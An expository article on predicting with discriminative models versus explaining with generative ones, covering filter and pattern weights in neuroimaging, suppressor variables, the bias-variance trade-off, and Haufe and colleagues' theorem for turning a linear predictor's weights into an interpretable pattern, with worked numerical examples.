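# Generative and Discriminative Models in Explanation: When the Model That Predicts Should Differ from the Model That Explains

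## Two directions of modelling and two meanings of explanation

In statistics and machine learning, a discriminative model computes a quantity of interest from a set of measurements, while a generative model describes how the measurements arise from that quantity and from other influences. The same data can support both. Suppose a research group trains a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, to tell from a recording of brain activity whether a patient is imagining a movement of the left hand or the right. In a brain-computer interface, which lets a paralysed patient communicate through such imagined movements, a correct answer is enough. A surgeon about to operate on the same patient needs to know which tissue is involved in the movement, to avoid cutting it. The classifier has a weight for every point of the recording. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models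 in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses both cases to warn that a surgeon who trusted a brain map drawn from those weights might cut the wrong areas and miss the right ones. The argument for predicting with one model and explaining with another starts from that warning.

### Two conditional probabilities

The inputs x are p measurements, x₁ to x_p. In a brain scan, each measurement is the signal in one voxel, a small cube of the imaged volume. The target y is the quantity of interest, such as a diagnosis, an age or which hand a patient is thinking of. A training set contains n samples, each with its inputs and known target.

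A discriminative model models p(y|x), the probability of each value of the target given the inputs. Logistic regression, the textbook example, computes that probability from a weighted sum of the inputs. A generative model models p(x|y), the probability of the inputs given the target, such as what scans look like among patients and among healthy people. Multiplying p(x|y) by p(y), the probability of each value of the target, gives the joint distribution p(x, y). *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) defines generative classifiers by that joint distribution. Its definition of discriminative classifiers is looser and includes direct maps from inputs to labels that don't use probabilities.

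A generative model, unlike a discriminative one, can produce artificial examples, as Bzdok and Yeo (2016) point out in *The Future of Data Analysis in the Neurosciences*. To produce one, we choose a value of y and then draw an x from p(x|y). Image and text generators are generative models in this broad sense, but the models that matter most here are far simpler and can be written on one line.

A generative model also predicts, by way of Bayes' rule:

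p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x)

Suppose a disease affects 10 of every 100 people scanned, and a brain region is visibly shrunken in 80% of patients and 20% of healthy people. Those percentages are a small generative model, because they describe the scan given the diagnosis. Among the 100 people, 8 patients and 18 healthy people will have the shrunken region, so a person who has it is ill with probability 8/26, or about 31%. This calculation doesn't require fitting a model from scan to diagnosis. Researchers who reconstruct what a person is watching from brain activity can also choose which direction to model. *Decoding the Semantic Content of Natural Movies from Human Brain Activity* contrasts "direct decoding" with "Bayesian decoding", in which the researcher models the brain's response to a stimulus and then inverts the model with Bayes' rule.

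The detour looks wasteful if prediction is the only aim. Ng and Jordan cite the standard objection, from the learning theorist Vladimir Vapnik, that one should solve the classification problem directly and never solve a more general problem first. A full account of how hundreds of thousands of voxels behave in patients is more general than a rule for telling patients from controls, but it is close to what the surgeon was asking for.

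### Patterns and filters

Linear models are enough to show where the two directions part. If every variable is measured from its own average, so that no constant terms are needed, the linear generative model is

x = a·y + noise

or, for a single input, x_j = a_j·y + noise_j. The vector a is the pattern. It has one entry per input, and the entry states how strongly, and in which direction, the target shows up there. If y is age in years and x_j is the brightness of a voxel, then a_j is the average change in that voxel for each additional year, and a voxel that does not change with age, on average, has an entry of zero. "Noise" is a wide term in this equation. It covers errors of the instrument, but also the heartbeat and all the brain activity that has nothing to do with the target.

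The linear discriminative model runs the other way:

ŷ = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_p x_p

The hat marks an estimate. For a yes-or-no target, the classifier compares the sum with a threshold. The vector w is called the filter, a term from signal processing, and it must both amplify the signal of interest and suppress everything else.

Since a and w each have one number per voxel, software can draw either as a coloured map of the brain. The two maps look like the same kind of object but show different quantities. The entry a_j describes how the target appears in voxel j, whereas w_j is the weight the model gives that voxel. A voxel with no trace of the target may still have a large weight because it helps cancel noise in other voxels (statisticians call such an input a suppressor).

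### Variance, covariance and latent factors

How much the filter differs from the pattern depends on how the inputs vary together, and the standard measure of this is covariance. The variance of one variable is the average squared distance from its mean, and the covariance of two variables is the average product of their distances from their means. Covariance is positive when the two tend to be high together and low together, negative when one tends to be high while the other is low, and zero when they have no linear relation.

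Suppose four people have readings of 2, 4, 6 and 8 in one voxel and 5, 6, 6 and 7 in another. The means are 5 and 6, so the differences from the mean are −3, −1, 1, 3 and −1, 0, 0, 1. The variances are 20/4 = 5 and 2/4 = 0.5. The covariance is (3 + 0 + 0 + 3)/4 = 1.5. The correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1, is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, which is about 0.95 here.

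The covariances between all pairs of p inputs form a square table with p rows and p columns, with the variances on the diagonal. For the two voxels above, the first row is 5 and 1.5, and the second is 1.5 and 0.5. We need two such tables. The input covariance Σ describes the inputs with signal and noise together, and the noise covariance C describes only the part of the inputs that the target does not account for. If the noise is uncorrelated with the target y, the entry of Σ for inputs i and j equals the corresponding entry of C plus the target's contribution, which is a_i·a_j times the variance of y.

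Inputs often covary because something unseen affects many of them at once. A heartbeat reaches many recording channels together. An electrode on the scalp picks up a mixture of electrical sources inside the head, and its neighbour picks up a slightly different mixture of the same sources. An unobserved variable of this kind is a latent factor. With K of them, s₁ to s_K, the generative model becomes

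x = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + a_K s_K + noise

where each factor has its own pattern. Sometimes an analyst has to estimate both the factors and their patterns from the inputs alone, which is possible only with further assumptions, because many different sets of factors would reproduce the same data. When a known target takes the place of a factor, the equation shrinks back to x = a·y + noise.

### The same pair under other names

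Several fields arrived at this pair of models and named it for themselves.

| Where the terms appear | From target or factor to inputs | From inputs to target |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | generative model | discriminative model |
| Analysis of brain signals | forward model | backward model |
| Brain imaging, with a known target | encoding model | decoding model |
| Study of artificial neural networks | encoding model | probe |

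Brain imaging began with generative models. The classical mapping techniques of the early 1990s modelled each voxel separately as a response to an experimental condition or a disease, then tested which voxels responded. The general linear model, the main tool of that tradition, is a special case of an encoding model, as *Encoding models for developmental cognitive computational neuroscience* notes. Decoding spread in the early 2000s, when researchers began to train classifiers on many voxels at once. Machine learning had its own version of the contrast. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) cites Rubinstein and Hastie in 1997, and then Ng and Jordan, for the pairing of logistic regression with naive Bayes, a generative classifier that treats the inputs as independent within each class. (In the notation above, naive Bayes with continuous inputs sets every off-diagonal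 entry of C to zero.) *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) equates the two vocabularies. Encoding models are p(x|y) and decoding models are p(y|x), and in machine learning they are called generative and discriminative models. Statisticians were also debating whether explaining and predicting call for different models. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) sets out that debate at length, though there "explaining" means testing causal theories.

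The columns match well but not perfectly. Linear discriminant analysis, a common classifier, is an exception. It estimates the average input in each class and a shared covariance table, then applies Bayes' rule, so Ng and Jordan count it as generative. Haufe and colleagues count it as a backward model because its weights multiply the inputs. These labels don't conflict, because "generative" and "discriminative" describe what the fitting procedure estimates, while "forward" and "backward" describe the direction in which a given set of weights runs. Direction is what matters when reading a map, and a vector w that multiplies the inputs is a filter however the analyst arrived at it.

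The words "encoding" and "decoding" can be misleading because, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) observe in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, they suggest a process and its reversal, as if the brain encoded a stimulus and then reconstructed it. Brain regions pass their signals onward, towards behaviour, so a decoder that recovers a picture from visual cortex runs in the opposite direction to the brain's own processing. It can show that the region contains information about the picture, but it does not model how the brain processes that information.

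### What an explanation is for

The surgeon and the engineer of the brain-computer interface might both ask for an explanation of the classifier but want different things. An explanation can describe what the model computes, including the weight it gives each input and how its output would change if an input changed. It can also identify which inputs carry information about the target, in this case the measurements that differ between left-hand and right-hand trials, whether or not any particular model uses them.

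For a linear discriminative model, the filter w fully answers the first question, since anyone can look up the weights and redo the sum. It does not explain why a weight falls where it does. In *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction*, Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2023) distinguish understanding how the model works from explaining how the world works, a contrast they take from Cynthia Rudin. Their method produces both a generative map for people to read and a discriminative map for making predictions.

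Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, made the same distinction for feature attribution methods, which score each input by its importance. In their first example, an applicant turned down by a bank wants to know what would change the decision. The decision came from one specific model, so the explanation should be true to that model, even if a different one would have served the bank equally well. In their second example, a laboratory measures gene activity in leukaemia patients to learn which genes determine the response to a drug. The particular model matters little here because many others would fit about equally well, so an explanation that leaves out an informative gene just because this model didn't use it is inadequate for the biologist.

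Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, and that being true to the model is right for most uses of explainable AI. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, lean the other way. They argue that the usual purposes of explanation, such as checking that a model is sound, making scientific discoveries and finding something to intervene on, all need information about how the data arose. They give the persuasive example of a radiologist who trusts an AI's cancer diagnosis on learning that it rests on a patch of tissue that also looks cancerous to a trained eye. This seems to be a question about the model, but the comparison only works if highlighted patches carry signs of cancer, which is a claim about the data. Even the loan case involves both kinds of question. Following advice to earn a higher salary may well change the bank's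 output, but whether it would make the applicant less likely to default is a separate question.

*ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents an attribution method for users who can see a model's predictions but cannot run the model on inputs of their own. These users cannot test how the model would respond to an altered input, so they can only obtain explanations that are true to the data.

Saying that a region "carries the target" describes an association. The region may reflect an imagined movement faithfully because it receives a copy of a signal produced elsewhere, and removing it might then leave the movement intact. A correct pattern shows where the signal appears, but the surgeon will eventually need to predict the effect of removing a region, which takes further assumptions about cause and effect.

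## Why the best predictor differs from the best account of the data

The best filter can differ from the pattern for two reasons. First, inputs share noise, so a predictor can use one input to remove noise from another. This difference would remain even with unlimited data. Second, an analyst has to estimate every weight from a limited sample, and a badly estimated weight can harm predictions more than a missing one. This second difference shrinks as the sample grows.

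### Noise that two inputs share

The simplest example has two recording channels. Haufe and colleagues imagine that the first picks up the signal of interest s along with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, while the second picks up only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The target s appears in the first channel but not in the second, so its pattern is (1, 0). Subtracting the second channel from the first gives x₁ − x₂ = s, so a filter with weights (1, −1) recovers the target without error. A map of that filter would show two equally strong spots, even though the second channel does not contain the target.

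Suppose s has a variance of 1, d has a variance of 4, and the two are independent. The best linear prediction of s from x₁ alone is x₁/5, with a mean squared error of 0.8. Always guessing the average gives an error of 1, and predicting from x₂ alone does no better. Using both channels reduces the error to zero.

The two weights are equal in size only because the disturbance is equally strong in both channels. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the disturbance enters the first channel with strength g and the second with strength h, the best weights are (1, −g/h). If the second channel picks up the heartbeat at a tenth of the strength that the first does, its weight is therefore −10, ten times the size of the weight on the channel that contains the signal.

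The inputs can also be recordings from different times. Suppose a researcher wants to detect the brain's response to a picture and records activity just before and just after the picture appears. The change between the two recordings is a better sign of a response than the later recording alone, because slow drifts affect both. A classifier may therefore put a large weight on the earlier recording. Haufe and colleagues point out that someone reading the weights could wrongly conclude that the earlier recording contains information about the response.

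### The best weights for two classes

Noise in one input is rarely an exact copy of noise in another, so we need a more general formula. Suppose the target has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and the generative model is x = a·y + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance C. The class means are then a and −a, and both classes have covariance C.

By Bayes' rule, the best guess is the class under which the observed x is more probable. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of a Gaussian density with mean μ is

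−½ (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)

where C⁻¹ is the inverse of C and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. We write this out once with μ = a and once with μ = −a, and subtract. The terms xᵀC⁻¹x and aᵀC⁻¹a occur in both expressions and cancel, which leaves

log p(x | y = +1) − log p(x | y = −1) = 2 aᵀC⁻¹x

The best classifier chooses +1 when this quantity is positive and −1 when it is negative. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the best filter is

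w ∝ C⁻¹a

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Only the direction of w matters, since doubling every weight would not change any decision. For data of this kind, no classifier, linear or otherwise, has a lower error rate.

The same weights, C⁻¹a, can be justified without assuming Gaussian noise. Applying a filter w to the inputs gives a signal part, (w·a)y, and a noise part with variance wᵀCw. Among linear filters, C⁻¹a gives the largest ratio of signal to noise.

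An analyst may have an estimate of the input covariance Σ but not of C. Fortunately, Σ⁻¹a has the same direction as C⁻¹a. Since Σ = C + v·aaᵀ, where v is the variance of y, multiplying Σ by C⁻¹a gives

Σ(C⁻¹a) = a + v·a(aᵀC⁻¹a) = (1 + vk)·a

where k = aᵀC⁻¹a is a single number. Multiplying both sides by Σ⁻¹ and rearranging, we get

Σ⁻¹a = C⁻¹a / (1 + vk)

The two vectors differ only in length. Ordinary least-squares regression also gives a vector in this direction, because it multiplies Σ⁻¹ by the covariances between the inputs and the target, which are v·a.

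Multiplying the pattern a by C⁻¹ to get the filter mixes the entries of a. So the weight on one voxel can depend on the noise in every other voxel and on which of those voxels the target appears in.

### A worked example

Haufe and colleagues illustrate this with two Gaussian classes whose means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). The classes differ in x₁ but have the same distribution of x₂. With the classes coded as y = ±1, the pattern is a = (1.5, 0). The noise covariance C has rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15).

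To invert a two-by-two table, we swap the diagonal entries, change the sign of the other two, and divide everything by the determinant, which here is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063. The rows of C⁻¹ are therefore (0.15, 0.30)/0.063 and (0.30, 1.02)/0.063. Multiplying by a gives

C⁻¹a = (0.225, 0.45)/0.063 ≈ (3.57, 7.14)

which is proportional to (1, 2). The best classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁, although x₂ has nothing to do with the class. Using Σ leads to the same answer. Its first entry is 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27 and its other entries are the same as in C, so Σ⁻¹a is proportional to (0.225, 0.45) as well.

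We can check the weight of 2 by replacing it with a variable t. The predictor x₁ + t·x₂ has class means of ±1.5 for every t, because x₂ averages zero in both classes. Its noise variance is 1.02 − 0.60t + 0.15t², which falls from 1.02 at t = 0 to a minimum of 0.42 at t = 2. Adding 2x₂ therefore removes almost three fifths of the noise variance without changing the class means. The error rate is the probability that Gaussian noise moves a case from its class mean across zero, a distance of 1.5.

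| Predictor | Class means | Noise variance | Correlation with the class | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | ±1.5 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 6.9% |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 50% |
| x₁ + 2x₂ | ±1.5 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 1.0% |

For example, suppose x₁ = −0.3 and x₂ = 0.6. From x₁ alone, we would guess the negative class. But x₂ contains only noise, and its covariance with the noise in x₁, divided by the variance of x₂, is −0.30/0.15 = −2. When x₂ is 0.6, we therefore expect noise of about −1.2 in x₁. Subtracting that noise from x₁ gives −0.3 + 1.2 = 0.9, so the positive class is the better guess.

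In a plot of x₁ against x₂, the noise forms a long, thin cloud that slopes downward, and the pattern points only about 17 degrees away from the cloud's long axis. A filter pointing along the pattern would collect the signal at full strength but also most of the noise. The best filter points about 81 degrees away from the long axis. It collects less signal than a filter of the same length pointing along the pattern, but it avoids a much larger share of the noise.

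However, the factor of two depends on the units. If we divide each input by its standard deviation, the weights become proportional to about (1, 0.43), so x₁ now has the larger weight. The example therefore doesn't show that x₂ is twice as important as x₁, but x₂'s weight is nonzero in any units.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, solve the same problem for any noise covariance. When only x₁ carries the target, the ratio of the weights is

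w₂/w₁ = −c·s₁/s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the two inputs and c is the correlation between them. The weight on x₂ is zero only if c is zero (leaving aside the case where x₁ has no noise at all). The strength of the target in x₁ does not appear in the formula, so the relative weight on x₂ is purely a fact about the noise.

The filter may need to change even when the relation between the target and the inputs stays the same. Suppose a second hospital's equipment has a noise covariance of +0.30 instead of −0.30. The pattern is still (1.5, 0), but the best weights are now proportional to (1, −2). Using the old weights (1, 2) there would raise the noise variance to 2.82 and the error rate to about 19%, much worse than using x₁ alone. Haufe and colleagues often see considerably different filters even in recordings from the same person in the same session, while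 the patterns stay relatively stable.

### When the filter and the pattern coincide

The filter points in the same direction as the pattern exactly when C⁻¹a is a multiple of a. This is the same as requiring

C·a = λ·a

for some positive number λ. A vector that keeps its direction when multiplied by a table in this way is an eigenvector of that table. So the filter and the pattern coincide if and only if the pattern is an eigenvector of the noise covariance. It makes no difference whether we check this with C or with Σ, because adding v·aaᵀ to C only changes λ.

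The condition holds whenever the noise is uncorrelated and has the same variance in every input. C is then a multiple of the identity (a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), so every vector is an eigenvector of C. The best filter adds up the inputs, weighting each in proportion to how strongly the target appears in it.

Haufe and colleagues give a simpler condition, that the inputs be uncorrelated, but it is neither sufficient nor necessary. Suppose the target appears equally in two inputs with uncorrelated noise, and the noise variance is 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The pattern is (1, 1), but the best filter is proportional to (1, ¼) because the second input is less reliable. When the noise is uncorrelated, the filter is still zero wherever the pattern is zero, so no input gets a weight without carrying the target. The filter and pattern can also coincide when the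 inputs are correlated. Suppose the noise in both inputs has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the target again appears equally in both. The pattern (1, 1) is then an eigenvector of C, so the best filter is also proportional to (1, 1), but such symmetry would be unlikely in a brain scan.

When the condition fails, an input that carries the target can also receive a misleading weight. If the noise correlation stays at 0.5 and the variances at 1, but the target appears with strength 1 in x₁ and b in x₂, the best weights are proportional to (1 − 0.5b, b − 0.5). At b = 0.5, the weight on x₂ is zero, although x₂ rises with the target. At b = 0.3, the weight is negative, so someone reading the map would get the direction of the effect wrong.

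The weights alone therefore can't show which inputs carry the target. The filter (1, 2) was best for the two Gaussian classes because x₂ helped cancel noise. It would also be best for two inputs with independent noise of equal variance if the target appeared twice as strongly in x₂ as in x₁. Haufe and colleagues point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that the same weights can cancel noise in one dataset and combine independent evidence in another.

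The problem can remain even after an analyst removes the correlations between the inputs. Sphering removes them by replacing the inputs with uncorrelated mixtures of them, each with a variance of 1. In a two-input problem of the same kind, *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) finds that the best classifier still puts weight on the second input after sphering. The worked example shows why. The usual symmetric form of sphering replaces x₂ with about 0.22x₁ + 2.85x₂. This mixture carries the target because it contains some of x₁, and its correlation with the class is about 0.33. The filter and the pattern now coincide, but they describe the mixtures, so a weight on the second mixture no longer refers to the voxel that produced x₂.

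### Suppressors

Psychologists have long known about inputs like x₂. According to *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991), P. Horst noticed in 1941 that a variable uncorrelated with the outcome can still improve predictions if it is correlated with other predictors. Horst named such variables suppressors because they suppress variance in the other predictors that is irrelevant to the outcome.

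The formula for regression with two inputs shows how this happens. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* sets it out for medical researchers, who are less familiar with suppression than with the other two paradoxes. If all variables have a variance of 1, the regression weights are

β₁ = (r_y1 − r₁₂·r_y2) / (1 − r₁₂²)

β₂ = (r_y2 − r₁₂·r_y1) / (1 − r₁₂²)

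where r_y1 and r_y2 are the correlations of the two inputs with the outcome and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. For a suppressor, r_y2 is zero, but β₂ is not zero as long as r₁₂ and r_y1 are not. In the example with two Gaussian classes, r_y1 is 0.83 and r₁₂ is −0.43, which gives β₂ = 0.44. The weight on the other input also changes, from 0.83 when x₁ is the only input to 1.02 when x₂ joins it.

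Later writers broadened the term in different ways. Conger's 1974 definition concerns that last effect, the increase in the weights of other inputs. *cc-Shapley* (2026) finds that the definitions by Horst, Darlington, Conger and Kim partly contradict one another or make sense only for linear models. It proposes a causal definition based on colliders, which are variables that two others both influence, as s and d influence x₁ in the first example. Under this definition, a suppressor is an input connected to the target by paths that contain colliders, and it may also carry information about the target on its own. This section uses the narrower sense, in which a suppressor is independent of the target and helps only by cancelling noise in other inputs.

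A collider explains how an input can be independent of the target and still be useful. In the first example, d alone gives no information about s. But if we know that s + d = 5 and then learn that d = 3, we can infer that s = 2. Wilming and colleagues contrast this with a confounder, a variable that influences both the target and another input. A confounder is associated with the target, and a model that relies on it may fail where that association is absent. Their example from image classification is a watermark.

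Haufe and colleagues give a plausible medical example of a suppressor: age, when predicting a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Healthy blood pressure rises with age, so a model can predict the disease better by correcting for age. Suppose, for illustration, that the normal reading is 100 plus half the person's age, and that the disease adds 15. A 30-year-old with a reading of 130 is 15 above normal and probably ill. A 70-year-old with a reading of 135 is at the normal level, though the reading is higher. The best predictor gives blood pressure a weight of 1 and age a weight of −½. A doctor who took these weights as a description of the disease would conclude that it mainly affects young people, when it is equally common at every age.

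A single weight can also be hard to interpret when an input plays two roles. If the disease in the example did become more common with age, age would both indicate risk and help correct the baseline. Its weight would then combine a positive contribution from the risk with a negative one from the correction, and the two could cancel out.

Whether to include a suppressor depends on what the model is for. *The Causal Structure of Suppressor Variables* (Kim, 2019) shows that Horst's suppressors are equivalent to instrumental variables, which economists and epidemiologists use to estimate causal effects. Researchers in psychological measurement had long recommended including suppressors in a regression, while researchers in causal inference had more recently advised leaving instrumental variables out. Kim resolves the conflict by pointing out that the first group wanted to predict and the second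 wanted to explain causes.

### What a limited sample changes

So far, the best weights have followed from known values of a and C. With a limited sample, the analyst must estimate the weights, and a predictor may do better by leaving out inputs that do carry the target. Shmueli explains this with a standard decomposition of the expected prediction error. Let f(x) be the true average of the target Y for cases with inputs x, and let f̂(x) be the prediction of a model fitted to a random training set. The expected squared error for a new case is

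E[(Y − f̂(x))²] = Var(Y) + bias² + Var(f̂(x))

The first term is the variance of the target among cases with the same inputs, which no model can remove. The bias is the difference between the true average f(x) and the average prediction over many possible training sets. The last term measures how much the prediction varies from one training set to another. According to Shmueli, someone testing a theory tries above all to make the bias small, because the model should match the process the theory describes. For prediction, only the total matters, so some bias is worth accepting if it reduces the last term by more than it adds to the total.

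A model with one coefficient is enough to show the trade. Suppose

y = βx + noise

where the noise has variance σ² and the n training values of x have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The least-squares estimate of β is correct on average but varies around the true value with a variance of σ²/n. For new cases with the same spread of x, the expected error of the fitted model is σ² + σ²/n. If we drop x and always predict zero, there is nothing to estimate, but we lose the contribution of x and the expected error is σ² + β². The false model, which leaves x out, therefore predicts better when

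β² < σ²/n

With σ² = 1 and β = 0.1, the two models have the same expected error at n = 100. With 50 samples, the expected error is 1.02 for the true model and 1.01 for the false one. With 1,000 samples, it is 1.001 for the true model and still 1.01 for the false one. In general, leaving x out improves prediction if its true coefficient is smaller than the standard error of the estimate, σ/√n.

The general result, which Shmueli takes from Wu, Harris and McAuley, covers a linear model that leaves out q inputs. The smaller model predicts better when

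qσ² > β₂ᵀX₂ᵀ(I − H₁)X₂β₂

Here X₂ contains the training values of the omitted inputs and β₂ their true coefficients. Multiplying by I − H₁ removes the part of the omitted inputs' contribution that a regression on the remaining inputs could reproduce. The right-hand side is therefore the part that the smaller model loses, squared and summed over the training set. Shmueli lists the circumstances that favour the smaller model: very noisy data, small true coefficients for the omitted inputs, high correlations among the inputs, and a small sample or a narrow range of values in the omitted inputs.

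An input can have a larger coefficient and still be worth omitting if it is correlated with one we keep. If both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is r, the condition for omitting the second becomes β₂²(1 − r²) < σ²/n. With 100 samples and σ² = 1, an uncorrelated input is worth omitting if its coefficient is below 0.1 in size. At a correlation of 0.95, the threshold rises to about 0.32, because the input we keep predicts most of the variation in the one we drop. The kept input's coefficient then averages β₁ + rβ₂ instead of β₁, so it includes some of the dropped input's contribution.

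Omitting many small effects can also remove a large part of an explanation, even when it improves prediction. For example, if the noise has a variance of 1, 100 uncorrelated inputs with coefficients of 0.05 together account for a fifth of the variance of the target. With 200 samples, omitting all of these inputs adds 100 × 0.05² = 0.25 to the expected error, while estimating all their coefficients adds 100/200 = 0.5, so the model that omits them predicts better.

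Shmueli describes a case in which useful predictive models left out informative data. In 2006 the film rental company Netflix released a large set of customer ratings and offered $1 million for a 10% improvement on its own predictions. A team from AT&T's research lab, which won two of the contest's progress prizes, tried adding facts about each film, such as its actors and director. The team was certain that these facts carried a significant signal, but adding them did not improve well-tuned models based on the ratings, presumably because the ratings already reflected them. Anyone studying why people like certain films would still want to know about the actors. Shmueli also quotes Hagerty and Srinivasan's 1991 warning that better predictions do not make a model truer.

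Estimation error can also make it better to leave out a suppressor. Suppose that in the example with x₁ and x₂, the target has a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 1, and the noise correlation is only 0.05 in size instead of 0.77. With unlimited data, the best predictor still gives x₂ a nonzero weight, but including it reduces the prediction error by only about 0.0005. Estimating that weight from n samples adds about 0.31/n to the error, so including x₂ improves prediction only with roughly 580 samples or more. In a smaller study, the better predictor would give x₂ a weight of zero, which would agree with the pattern, but only because there were too few samples for the noise in x₂ to improve prediction.

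## Turning a predictor's weights into a pattern

The best filter is proportional to Σ⁻¹a, so multiplying it by Σ recovers the pattern a, up to a scale factor. An analyst who has fitted a linear predictor therefore needs only its weights and the covariance of the inputs to map the pattern. Haufe and colleagues proved a more general result that assigns a pattern to any linear filter, but the pattern assigned to a bad filter may not be the target's.

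### The theorem

Let ŝ = w·x be the output of a linear predictor. The letter s stands for a latent factor, because the theorem also covers filters fitted without a known target. We look for a generative model in which this output is the factor:

x = a·ŝ + ε

Here ε is the part of the inputs that a·ŝ leaves over. The theorem makes one assumption, that ε is uncorrelated with ŝ. If we multiply both sides by ŝ and average over the data, the left side becomes the covariance of each input with ŝ. This is Σw, because ŝ is itself xᵀw and the average of x·xᵀ is Σ. On the right, the term with ε vanishes and leaves a times the variance of ŝ. Therefore

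a = Σw / Var(ŝ)

No other vector satisfies the assumption, so each filter has exactly one pattern. If we define a by this formula, the remainder x − a·ŝ is always uncorrelated with ŝ, so the assumption can never fail. It only defines what counts as noise relative to this output and doesn't guarantee that the output resembles the target.

Each entry a_j in the formula is also the slope from regressing input j separately on the prediction. Parra and colleagues proposed this regression in 2005, and Haufe and colleagues later showed that it gives the same answer as their own theorem.

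For several outputs at once, we put the filters in the columns of a table W and find the patterns in the columns of

A = ΣWΣŝ⁻¹

where Σŝ is the covariance table of the outputs. If the outputs are uncorrelated, the last factor only rescales each pattern. If they are correlated, it works as in multiple regression, so that each pattern describes one output with the others held fixed.

For the two recording channels x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, the filter (1, −1) extracts the signal s, and the filter (0, 1) extracts the disturbance d. With as many independent outputs as inputs, the formula reduces to the inverse of Wᵀ, and no noise term remains. The resulting patterns are (1, 0) for the signal and (1, 1) for the disturbance, which match how s and d enter the channels. The pseudoinverse, the usual substitute when a matrix has no inverse, does not recover the signal's pattern from the first filter alone.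 It gives (½, −½), which is the same filter rescaled. Getting the pattern from a single filter requires information about the inputs, which Σ provides.

For the example with two Gaussian classes, Σ has rows (3.27, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15), and the best filter is (1, 2). The product Σw has the entries

3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67

−0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

The uninformative input x₂ gets an entry of zero because its covariance with the output through x₁ (−0.30) cancels its covariance through its own weight (+0.30). Dividing the covariances by the output's variance, 2.67, gives the pattern (1, 0). The original pattern was (1.5, 0). The lengths differ because the new pattern gives the change in each input per unit of the output, while the original gave the change per unit of the class label.

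A pattern can also be converted back into a filter. Haufe and colleagues suggest taking a pattern from one dataset, or from a computational model, and computing the filter that suits the noise in another dataset. In the earlier example, the old filter failed at the second hospital, but the old pattern still holds, and the hospital can estimate its own Σ from recordings without any diagnoses. Multiplying the old pattern by the inverse of the new Σ gives (1, −2), the best filter for that hospital's equipment.

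### Least squares and single-input covariance

For ordinary least-squares regression, the theorem has a deflating consequence. The least-squares filter is w = Σ⁻¹c, where c contains the covariance of each input with the target. Multiplying by Σ gives

Σw = ΣΣ⁻¹c = c

The pattern is therefore proportional to the covariance of each input with the target, which the analyst could have computed without fitting a predictor. This holds exactly in the training sample as well as in the limit of unlimited data. Least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every input, so replacing the target with its prediction doesn't change these covariances.

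Linear discriminant analysis is a special case of least-squares regression with suitably coded classes, and its pattern is the difference between the two class means. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that both methods improve prediction of the target but give results that are no more interpretable than those from analyzing each input separately.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes the pattern from unpenalised discriminant analysis as completely free of suppressors. This is true of the population values, but in a finite sample, the class means of a suppressor differ slightly by chance. In the sample that Haufe and colleagues drew for their two-class example, x₂ had a correlation of 0.04 with the class. Pattern entries therefore need significance tests, just as single-input covariances do.

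The transformation adds something when there is no known target. Methods such as independent component analysis extract factors from the inputs alone by searching for outputs with particular statistical properties. An analyst can then compare the inputs only with the output.

The pattern also differs from single-input covariance when the predictor comes from another fitting procedure, such as logistic regression or a regression that penalises large weights. It then describes how each input varies with this predictor's output. Brain-imaging researchers often compute it for such predictors. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, for example, uses kernel ridge regression, a penalised method, to predict behaviour from the connections between brain regions. Its importance scores are the covariances between each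 connection and the predicted score in the training data, averaged over 40 splits of the sample. *Translating phenotypic prediction models from big to small anatomical MRI data* computes the same kind of covariance for a predictor built on a neural network, although the theorem covers only linear filters.

The theorem's formula scales the map by dividing by the variance of the prediction, but PennLINC, a brain-imaging laboratory, tells its members to normalise by the actual variable of interest. For a single output, this choice doesn't change the map's shape, because either method divides every entry by the same number.

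### Sparse weights

A common response to an unreadable weight map is to force most of the weights to zero. The lasso does this by penalizing the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which may shrink a map of many thousands of voxels to a few dozen spots. The target may still appear outside those spots, and it may not appear in all of them.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the penalty acts on w while the pattern is proportional to Σw. Suppose we add a third channel to the heartbeat example, x₃ = s + d + e, where e is independent noise. The only linear filter that recovers s exactly is (1, −1, 0). This filter is sparse, but it gives zero weight to x₃, which contains the signal, and nonzero weight to x₂, which does not. The pattern is (1, 0, 1), which correctly shows the signal in x₁ and x₃ only.

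Haufe and colleagues note that a sparse filter can extract a factor that contributes to many channels, while a filter with no zeros can extract a factor present in only one, as the filter (1, 2) does in the two-class example. They concede in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that sparse models have the practical advantage of leaving fewer inputs to investigate, but each of those inputs could still be a suppressor.

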